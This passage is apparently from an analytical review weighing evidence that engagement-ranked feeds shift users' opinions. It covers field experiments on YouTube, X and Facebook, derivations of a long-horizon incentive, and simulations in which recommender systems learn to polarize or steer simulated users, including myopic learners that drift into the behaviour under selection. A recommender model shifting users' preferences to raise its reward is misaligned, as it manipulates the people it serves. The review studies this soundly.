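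Some of the existing work fits his description. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, starts from the worry that social media polarizes people and credits Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper as its main inspiration. Sparr built a simulation that rewarded software for moving users' political beliefs. He says he isn't trying to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that current methods could do it. The simulation may be sound, but Sparr's concern doesn't give others a new reason to worry.

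Other people are harder to explain this way. Russell had worked on AI for decades before social media existed, and he came to feeds from a general worry about machines with badly chosen goals. He was selected too, but by a different argument, so his example answers Shah's complaint about the popular case without making him a neutral judge. Adomavicius and colleagues are close to what Shah should want because they came to the subject through research on ratings. But although they found influence, they never claimed that systems learn to exploit it. The most visible change of mind went the other way, when Vendrov and Nixon conceded that their evidence of harm was weak. They didn't conclude that the claim was false, so their concession counts for less than the defections in the example.

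Engineers at platform companies could provide a better test than any of these people. The companies assign them to ranking teams without first asking their views on filter bubbles, and they see data that outsiders don't. Asking them what they believe when they join and again two years later would show how often they change their minds, and in which direction. The answers would have to be anonymous, because an engineer who comes to think that the feed is changing people might not say so openly while working for the company that runs it.

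## Whether everyone misread the same evidence about social media

Few of the people who warned about feeds between 2016 and 2020 could see a platform's internal data. Many of them reasoned from the same public episodes: the Cambridge Analytica scandal, reports that YouTube was turning viewers into extremists, and growing hostility between Republicans and Democrats. If those episodes were misleading, people with different politics and analogies could have studied them separately and still made the same mistake, like Hudson's three sixteenth-century believers in a moving sun.

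A shared misreading is easier to test than a shared analogy or shared politics, because the early inferences can be compared with the results of several large experiments on feeds published since then.

### What the early episodes showed

The Cambridge Analytica scandal revealed what data the firm had, but not how its political advertising had affected anyone. Even perfectly effective advertising would have been weak evidence for the preference-manipulation claim, because a campaign can pick a message and pay to spread it without a ranking system that gains clicks by changing its users' preferences.

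Figures about Russian interference in the 2016 election were also easy to misread. Facebook reported in 2017 that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, had reached as many as 126 million Americans. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*, those posts made up only about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their feeds. At that rate, someone who saw 200 items a day would see one of the posts about every four months. Some people may have seen far more than the average, and David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, accepts that rare misinformation can have a large impact. But we can't tell from the number of people reached whether the posts changed any of them.

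The YouTube story had more evidence behind it. In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that the site "appears to constantly up the stakes", leading viewers from Trump rallies to white supremacist rants and from jogging to ultramarathons. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same year that YouTube often recommended more extreme videos to viewers who showed a political bias. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that a growing number of academic studies take such harms for granted and use them to motivate related research. A reader who counted those studies as further evidence of harm could be counting the same few articles many times.

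In 2020 Manoel Ribeiro and colleagues published an influential audit of 349 YouTube channels and more than 330,000 videos. People who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely than others to comment later on "alt-right" channels. Many recommendations also led from the milder channels to the alt-right ones, though the researchers found none that led there directly from mainstream media. As Liu and colleagues point out, the audit couldn't separate the software's influence from the users' own preferences. Someone who was already becoming an extremist would leave the same pattern of comments.

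Ribeiro later co-wrote a study that gives the opposite impression. It used automated accounts that first copied real people's viewing histories, and found that YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history once an account switched to moderate videos. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Ribeiro as saying that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do. Other audits were less reassuring. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme along the way.

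Audits that use automated accounts can show what a site offers, but not whether it changes opinions, because the accounts have none. To show that the site manipulates preferences, one must also show that people watch what it offers, that watching changes them, and that the software favors those videos *because* the changed viewers score better on the measure it optimizes. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* skips most of this argument. The watchdog group's researchers made hundreds of clicks on YouTube, kept getting videos with the same political slant, and concluded that the platform drives polarization.

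Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, list three common misperceptions, including the beliefs that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content and that social media is a primary cause of polarization. Rothschild, a co-author, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos very rarely end up at Nazi websites. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a finding that only 0.4 percent of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. However, researchers quoted by Paul, in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, warn that even low levels of amplification could do damage across YouTube's user base, which includes about 247 million Americans.

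### Who relied on the episodes

A shared misreading of the evidence about social media can explain agreement only among people who relied on that evidence. Chollet posted his thread in response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Vendrov and Nixon warned of political radicalization. Harris and Russell pointed to polarization, though Russell's general theory could have led him to worry about social media feeds without any scandal.

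Pariser published in 2011, too early to have relied on any of this. Zuboff's example of Pokémon Go would hold even if no feed had changed a political opinion. Armstrong and Krueger's group derived an incentive from assumptions about how software learns, so their arguments don't depend on the episodes, although the news may have encouraged Krueger's group to use feeds as an example. Adomavicius and colleagues ran their own experiments on ratings.

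The misreading explanation therefore undermines agreement about the occurrence claim much more than agreement about the incentive claim. If it is right, people who relied on the episodes should also be the most confident about what platforms had already done. Russell and the critics did treat the damage as established, while Krueger's and Carroll's groups were more cautious. But theorists might have been cautious about the facts even if the episodes had been excellent evidence, so this difference doesn't show whether the episodes were misleading. Neither does Shah's low opinion of the popular arguments. To find out, researchers had to change people's feeds and measure the effects.

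### Whether a different feed changes opinions

Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface, using real videos and recommendations from the site, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four preregistered experiments. In three of them, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video for some participants, while others saw three that did, making their selection more one-sided than YouTube's own. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

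The slant changed what people watched. Conservatives who received slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones. Among liberals, the slant raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 points. But opinions hardly changed, and most of the effects on them were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments. On a scale from 0 for the most liberal views to 1 for the most conservative, slanted recommendations in that experiment made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and had an effect of 0.05 on moderates who had begun with a conservative video.

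The experiments could detect persuasion. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then received slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This makes it less likely that the opinion survey was too crude to register a change.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. About 1,000 participants watched fixed sequences of videos on the minimum wage, some equally extreme throughout and some increasingly extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. The researchers also analyzed video transcripts and found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not become steadily more extreme. Extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

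Twenty-three minutes is short compared with years on YouTube. Liu and colleagues reply that a typical persuasion experiment is much shorter. They reviewed a decade of such studies in one leading journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those studies had strong effects. This is a good answer to the objection that nothing could happen in 23 minutes, but it doesn't rule out small changes that build up.

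Suppose that each daily session moves a viewer by 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 to 0.04 that the main experiments could reliably detect. If a fraction $r$ of the total shift remains when the next session begins, then the shift after $n$ sessions is

$$0.01\times\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

If half of it fades each day, the total never exceeds 0.02. If only 5 percent fades, the total reaches about 0.19 after two months and levels off at 0.20, a fifth of the whole scale. The first session looks the same in both cases, so a one-session experiment can't distinguish them.

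Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and several others. A small group of viewers might be much more susceptible than the rest, and the experiments didn't tailor recommendations to each person's history. YouTube also changed its system in 2019, so Tufekci may have been right about the system she saw.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, lasted longer and changed people's feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's cooperation. A language model checked political posts for eight traits, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. The extension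 left feeds unchanged for three days, then for seven days moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added flagged posts to others'. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 points warmer than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans took about three years to become that much more hostile to the other party.

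Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. We also don't know how long they lasted, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but neither showed a significant effect in the final survey. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts were responsible, and about three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

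This experiment supports the influence claim, at least for feelings about political opponents. It doesn't support the occurrence claim, because the researchers decided which posts to move, and X's own software might never have made those changes.

### Switching a feed off and switching it on

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election. It moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the platforms' ranked feeds to chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet three months on the chronological feeds had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization.

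This was one of four papers from the project. In another, researchers reduced how much content people saw from sources that shared their politics, and also found no effect on polarization. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the results as evidence that changing users' feeds could do little to depolarize them.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. So for part of the study, the chronological feed was compared with an unusually cautious ranked feed. The objection mainly concerns what Guess and colleagues concluded about exposure to misinformation, but a comparison with Facebook's normal ranking might also have produced different results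 for attitudes.

More generally, an experiment that switches a feed off would find no effect whether the feed had never influenced participants or had influenced them permanently. Most participants had presumably used ranked feeds for years before the experiment began. If the ranking had already changed their opinions, and those opinions lasted, three months without it would change very little.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when people start using X's ranked feed as well as when they stop. They recruited active X users in the United States in the summer of 2023, randomly assigned them to a ranked or a chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 percent had been using the ranked feed before the experiment and 24 percent the chronological one.

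Among the 1,206 people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made political views more conservative. Of those who switched, 25.2 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed. People who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Among the 3,759 people who had already been using the ranked feed, switching it off changed the index by only about 0.02, which was not statistically significant. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12.

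Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whom people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organizations, and it favored conservative posts. Of those who switched to it, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Once someone follows an activist, the activist's posts appear in their chronological feed too, even without the ranking. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

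The same process could explain Meta's null result, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't test it on Facebook. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were also somewhat older, better educated and more interested in hard news than those who accepted the default. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but the adjustment couldn't account for any differences in traits nobody measured, such as a desire for control. People who dislike having software choose their posts might respond unusually strongly when it does.

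Experiments that take people off a platform avoid part of the problem, because people also stop seeing the accounts they follow. As Gauthier and colleagues note, one such experiment in 2018 found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. Another, during the 2020 election, found a drop in net votes for Trump, though the result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. But people who leave a platform also lose their friends' posts, the arguments and the habit of checking, so these effects may not come from ranking.

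The X experiment shows that a deployed ranking system can change opinions, a claim previously based mostly on anecdotes in the early warnings. The ranking moved opinions in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, and left Democrats largely unaffected. Switching the ranked feed on or off had no significant effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. People who predicted that feeds would drive both sides apart were therefore right that feeds influence people but wrong about how, at least on X that summer.

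Even this shift wasn't clearly a change in what people want. A user may have followed a conservative activist because the ranked feed showed them an account they would always have liked, as with Freitas-Groff's unfamiliar YouTube channel. People may have changed their views on Ukraine because they learned or came to believe new things about the war. The shift in policy priorities, about 0.11 standard deviations, comes closest to a preference shift because it concerns what people want the government to work on. But new beliefs about crime or inflation could also have produced it.

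### Whether higher engagement is the reason

Most of these experiments measured both attitudes and engagement, so we can at least check whether the two changed together, as we would expect if the occurrence claim is true.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Attitudes | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, three months | Ranked to chronological | No detectable change | Much less time spent |
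| Liu and colleagues, 23 minutes | More one-sided recommendations | Few and small changes | 7.3 minutes more in one group, 4.9 fewer in another |
| Piccardi and colleagues, seven days | Fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 points out of 100 | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks | Chronological to ranked | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
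| Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks | Ranked to chronological | No detectable change | Down 0.06, not significant |

In the Facebook and Instagram experiment, engagement fell without any detectable change in attitudes. So ranking could hold people's attention without continually reshaping their politics, perhaps by showing them things they already liked, as Freitas-Groff expected.

In Piccardi's experiment, people whose feeds contained more hostile posts became colder towards the other party, but they didn't visit X more often or spend significantly more time there. They reposted 1.07 percent of what they saw, against 0.52 percent in the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A larger study might find a real increase in engagement. On this evidence, though, making users more hostile would have done little to raise a system's engagement score over a week.

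The same researchers suggest a simpler way that ranking could increase hostility. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. A system that ranks by engagement would therefore probably show people more politics, some of it hostile. If so, the system would change its users only as a by-product, as the myopic recommender did in the toy example.

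Users became both more engaged and more conservative only when Gauthier and colleagues switched the ranked feed on. But posts in that feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and popular posts may hold anyone's attention. The feed might have leaned conservative because the popular posts did. Gauthier and colleagues also note that such effects can depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, in which case the shift might serve a purpose unrelated to clicks. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the feed made users more conservative because conservative users are more profitable.

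All four sets of experiments focused on political attitudes, which may be the wrong place to look for this kind of incentive. A recommender that benefited from changing its users might give them a taste for short videos or celebrity quarrels, where there is always more to watch, without changing their political views. Surveys about gun control and Zelensky would not detect that change. The accounts people follow are a better indicator of what they want to see, but only Gauthier and colleagues reported an effect on which accounts people followed.

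A more direct experiment would randomly assign users to one of two recommender systems, one trained to get the next click and the other to get the most clicks over several months. The occurrence claim would have strong support if the second system led more people to tastes that are easy to serve, and if those people still clicked more after everyone moved to the same feed. Outside researchers can't run this experiment on X or YouTube because they don't control the training, but experiments with chat assistants can come closer.

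### What happens to the people who post

Feeds also influence the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages, and people learn what spreads. As they adjust, the supply of posts changes for everyone. Feeds could therefore do serious damage even if they barely change individual viewers' beliefs in an experiment.

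Experiments that switch individual viewers to another feed are almost certain to miss this effect. If ten years of ranking had made the average post 20 percent angrier, and researchers then moved half of their participants to a chronological feed, both halves would still see posts by people who learned to write for the ranked feed. Both would therefore see angrier posts than if ranking had never existed. The experiment would measure only the remaining difference between the feeds, which could be close to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own study, which kept the set of available videos largely fixed.

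Clementson's article is a commentary, and its argument is compatible with every result in the table, including the null results, so those results can't support it. To test the argument, researchers would have to examine posts directly, for example by comparing what the same people write before and after a platform changes its ranking, or by changing the feed for whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts.

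The argument also does not fit the preference-manipulation claim neatly. Someone who learns that insults get reposted may write more of them without liking them any better. The platform gains more engaging posts to rank, but even a myopic ranking system would encourage people to write such posts by showing the most engaging ones to more readers.

### How much of the early case survives

The experiments count most strongly against the claim that YouTube caused mass radicalization. Even deliberately one-sided recommendations had little immediate effect, and the increasingly extreme sequences had none that the researchers could detect. It remains possible that the effect is slower, is limited to a small and susceptible group, or occurred under the older version of YouTube. But Tufekci and others described the process as already happening to people on a vast scale.

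The influence claim has better support than it had in 2018, because researchers have since changed feeds on X and measured changes in users' feelings and political opinions. Most of the early critics had no such evidence, and the fact that later experiments partly support them doesn't make their agreement more independent. The experiments would support the influence claim just as well if nobody had warned about it beforehand.

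Skeptics can share a misreading too. Anyone who took the Meta results to mean that ranking had never influenced people relied on an experiment that couldn't show this. The four papers from that project also shouldn't be counted as four separate discoveries. Some of the skeptical papers share authors as well. Andrew Guess led the chronological-feed study and co-wrote the YouTube experiments. Brendan Nyhan led another of the Meta papers, and he and Rothschild, whose remarks supplied much of the press coverage, co-wrote the article on common misperceptions about misinformation. Their experiments remain good evidence, but their shared interpretation should be discounted as much as the critics'.

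Very little of the early agreement on the occurrence claim still counts as evidence. The X experiment comes closest to supporting the claim, because a deployed system changed people's opinions while their engagement rose. But it covered only one platform during one summer, and it doesn't establish whether the change in opinions contributed to the rise in engagement or whether the rise came only from showing people more popular posts.

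## What derivations and simulations show without appeal to agreement

Experiments on real feeds can measure how people change, but they rarely show why a system favored the items that changed them. The incentive claim is easier to check because it follows from a few lines of mathematics. Someone who has worked through those lines learns almost nothing more from hearing how many groups found them. Anyone with the code can also check a simulation by rerunning it, and Kasirzadeh and Evans published their code. A second checker may still catch a slip, but the assumptions behind a derivation or simulation matter most, and counting its supporters doesn't reveal them.

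### The decision problem

Suppose a system makes a recommendation $a_t$ to a user at each step $t$. The state $s_t$ contains everything that affects how the user will respond, including the user's preferences. The response earns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, such as 1 for a click, and the recommendation also affects the next state. Computer scientists call this a Markov decision process. A long-horizon system maximizes the expected value of

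$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Let $V(s)$ be the largest total the system can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards. Then the value of making recommendation $a$ now is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. For a myopic system $\gamma$ is 0, so only the first term matters. A long-horizon system does better to recommend $b$ than the user's current favorite $a$ whenever

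$$r(s,a)-r(s,b)<\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,b\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right]\right).$$

The left side is the response that the system gives up now, which was 0.2 clicks in the toy case with sensational items. The right side is the expected later gain. For preferences to contribute to that gain, $a$ and $b$ must leave the user with different preferences, and some preferences must lead to more response than others. If both conditions hold and the gain is large enough, the policy that maximizes the total will shift the user's preferences. The derivation assumes no particular learning algorithm, so it applies to every algorithm that gets close to the maximum.

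The state includes more than preferences, so a system can have other reasons to give up clicks now, such as learning about the user from an unpopular recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition separates these cases by comparing the policy a system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the system exploits what they call "user tampering". Nobody can run this comparison on a live platform, but in a simulation it defines exactly what it means for a system to change users *because* this raises its score.

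A real recommender never observes preferences directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The system can still steer users without any record of what they want, because it only has to detect which sequences of recommendations get more clicks.

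A myopic system has no such reason to steer people's preferences, though it can still shift them as a by-product. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a system with no incentive either way, because one that protected everyone's current preferences would also resist changes that come from good arguments and evidence.

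### A causal test for the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) reach a similar result in *Agent Incentives* by drawing the problem as a diagram. One node represents the system's decision, another represents its reward, and others represent relevant parts of the world. Arrows run from causes to effects. For a recommender, they run from the posts it selects to the user's later opinions, and from those opinions to clicks.

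Their test asks what would happen if a variable $X$ took the value that some other decision $d$ would have given it, while the system's actual decision kept all its other effects. Let $U$ be the reward and $U_{X_d}$ the reward after this substitution. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_d}\right]\neq\mathbb{E}\left[U\right],$$

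given what the system knows when it decides. For example, a user might see apolitical posts while holding the opinions that political posts would have produced. If the user would then click more or less, the system can affect its reward by way of opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on to the reward.

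Their definition corrects one from 2019, which *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes for overstating a system's incentives by including events the system can't bring about. For example, a recommender might earn more clicks if it could choose the opinions its users had before they joined, but no arrow in the causal diagram leads from its posts to those opinions.

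The diagram also shows why the horizon matters. Today's item changes the preferences behind tomorrow's click. If only today's click counts, no path leads from the recommendation through the changed preferences to the reward, so the diagram rules out the incentive. Counting tomorrow's click creates that path, which makes the incentive possible but not certain. In the toy case, for example, conversion was too rare for ten steps of steering to increase the total reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and requires known causal links. The diagram therefore can't replace the measurements needed to apply the inequality.

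It does suggest a remedy, which is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to the reward. The prediction model could learn from people's responses to posts shown one at a time. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who became interested in politics independently of the feed would keep getting recommendations based on their earlier interests. Ashton and Franklin add that the remedy ignores whether users welcome a change.

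### How training can expose a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues showed that telling a system to maximize only the next response can fail to prevent the problem, depending on the training method. One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
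| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but it reduces the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. "Cooperating" represents giving up immediate reward to improve the learner's future circumstances, such as by showing someone an unpopular item to change their tastes. The learners had a discount factor of 0, so they should have defected.

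With ordinary training, the learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. The reward and each learner's horizon stayed the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that has been cooperating is collecting higher rewards at selection time, so the method copies it. Larger populations and more frequent selection made this failure more common.

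A myopic learner can fail without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But a learner that seldom changes its behavior mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, so cooperation can seem at least as good as defection.

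To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so that another learner inherited the benefit of each sacrifice. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen under ordinary training, but remained as high as 20 percent in one setting with ten learners. Since removing the benefit mostly removed the behavior, we can be fairly confident that the benefit caused it.

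A company could run a slower version of the same selection without noticing. It might train several myopic recommenders, try each on different users for a month, and keep the one with the most engagement. If one happened to give its users more profitable tastes, the comparison would favor it, even though no engineer had asked for a long horizon. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether the recommenders' effects on users' tastes differ enough to stand out from everything else that affects engagement.

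Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Each time the system puts an article at the top of a user's feed, the user becomes more interested in its topic, and becomes more or less likely to return depending on how interesting the article is to them. Over 20 trials, population-based training of 20 learners made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed interests more overall.

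They stress that users in this service change by construction, whatever the training method, so the finding concerns only the additional change. It appeared only among learners that were more than 60 percent accurate. At lower accuracy, users changed less under population-based training than under ordinary training. Rotating the learners didn't work here either, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the prisoner's dilemma that the benefit explains the behavior.

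### Polarizing simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an algorithm closer to those in commercial use would steer people. Their system makes 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing items with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Each right-wing recommendation multiplies this user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way, and centrists don't change. The rule for these changes draws on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

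The system learned by simple Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy for such a problem. The deep version common in industry might have converged on a harmless policy even if steering users produced more reward. In 10,000 test runs for each user, the system typically began by showing left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, which helped it identify them. In the second quarter of the session it showed them mostly right-wing items, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing items to these users, who had by then become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with types of user that were not in the training data.

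A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the source that had earned the most clicks per item. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system learned to polarize people even though a safer policy did about as well. But the similar rewards also suggest that steering earned little extra, so noise on a real platform could easily obscure the incentive, as Freitas-Groff expected. Both readings are uncertain because the crude policy wasn't free of polarization either. Its ten random recommendations included about three opposing items on average, and it polarized people too.

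The gain from steering depends on the strength of the polarization rule. Showing the strong left user only left-wing items yields 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing item raised the chance of a click on a left-wing item by 10 percent, showing seven right-wing items and then 23 left-wing ones would yield about 18. At 3 percent, the best plan of this kind would yield about 12.1 clicks, and at 2 percent steering would reduce clicks. These figures assume that the system has already identified the user's type.

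The direction of the rule is also open to doubt. If it were right, the ranked feed's extra conservative posts would have made Democrats in the X experiment more left-wing, but their views hardly changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans concede that they greatly simplified polarization and say they wanted to see whether an algorithm would exploit such an effect if it existed. The algorithm did exploit it, and that result doesn't depend on whether real people react as the simulated users do.

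### Estimating a shift and penalizing it

Carroll and colleagues tested a way to detect preference shifts before a company releases a new system. They represented each simulated user's tastes as an angle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The simulation thus includes the advantage that a recommender gains from predictable users, which Russell described in *Human Compatible*.

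Long-horizon training drove users' tastes to a single spot. Myopic training moved them in the same direction, but less far. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and moved in the opposite direction. To measure the shift, Carroll and colleagues asked how much engagement the items users chose would have produced under the users' initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

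| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system earned 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but from items that would have been worth nothing to the same users at the start. Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-horizon system on the equally weighted sum of all three measures (last column), and it kept users much closer to both comparison points. Its engagement was 5.28, about 30 percent below 7.49. They describe this drop as slight, but a company might well refuse to accept it.

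These figures come from training and testing with full access to the simulated users. In practice a company would have only records of what people saw and chose, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on such records to predict how tastes would change. This model badly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalized long-horizon system, giving 2.05 for the bottom figure in the table when the true value was −1.09. But it still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, which would be enough to choose between the two systems, though not to show that either is safe.

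Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like this. Their results show that the problem can arise and that a penalty can reduce it, but not how often either would happen outside the simulation.

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) compared a wider range of recommendation algorithms in *Understanding or Manipulation*. They are a different team from the designers of the "influence path" that led Eric to a romance. In their benchmark, each simulated user first scores every item separately, before any recommender is involved, which identifies the user's favorites. The recommender then learns and interacts with the user. The published version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), names two measures. The Manipulation Score measures whether users click on more items while a smaller proportion of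 their clicks go to favorites, which the benchmark counts as manipulation. Preference Shift measures long-term change in the scores that users give to items on their own.

In four simulated settings, algorithms that earned more clicks also manipulated users' preferences more. Algorithms that used a user's recent history caused larger preference shifts, and those trained on data from a more manipulative system became more manipulative.

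The share of clicks on favorites can fall without any change in users' preferences. One algorithm placed an item next to similar but worse ones, which made it look better by comparison. A myopic system can do this within a single list, and the user's tastes may be the same afterwards. The result is therefore similar to Kleinberg's bowl of chips, where behavior misrepresents what people want. Only the Preference Shift measures the kind of change that the preference-manipulation claim is about. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that deciding whether such a shift was harmful inevitably involves a debate about values.

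### How general the results are

These simulations use quite different learning algorithms, so their results don't depend on a quirk of one method. But all of them need a rule for how recommendations change people, and the researchers supplied it.

| Simulation | Learning method | How users change |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Myopic learners, with and without selection | Interest in a topic rises whenever an article on it appears at the top |
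| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Long-horizon Q-learning | Opposing items strengthen the user's existing side |
| Carroll and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, myopic and long-horizon | Users move towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy |

The two simulations use opposite rules for how a left-wing user responds to a right-wing article. In Krueger's news service, the user becomes more interested in right-wing articles, while in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the user becomes more interested in left-wing ones. A system that learned to steer users in one simulation would steer them the wrong way in the other. The agreement between the simulations is therefore evidence for a general incentive to exploit whatever effect recommendations have, but it doesn't show how real feeds would affect users.

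*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should take such rules from experimental psychology and check whether they make plausible predictions. It criticizes Carroll's group for borrowing a theory of how people choose their own preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommender systems. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents. The paper also criticizes a model by Ray Jiang and others because interest in one type of content grows without limit, which is implausible for real people. Krueger's news service looks extreme by a similar standard, since it typically ends up with only one type of user.

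To show what a psychological basis would involve, Curmei and colleagues built models of three known effects. Mere exposure makes people like what they see often. If $\pi_t$ is the user's preferences and $v_t$ the recommended item, both written as lists of numbers, then each recommendation moves the user a fraction $g$ of the way towards the item:

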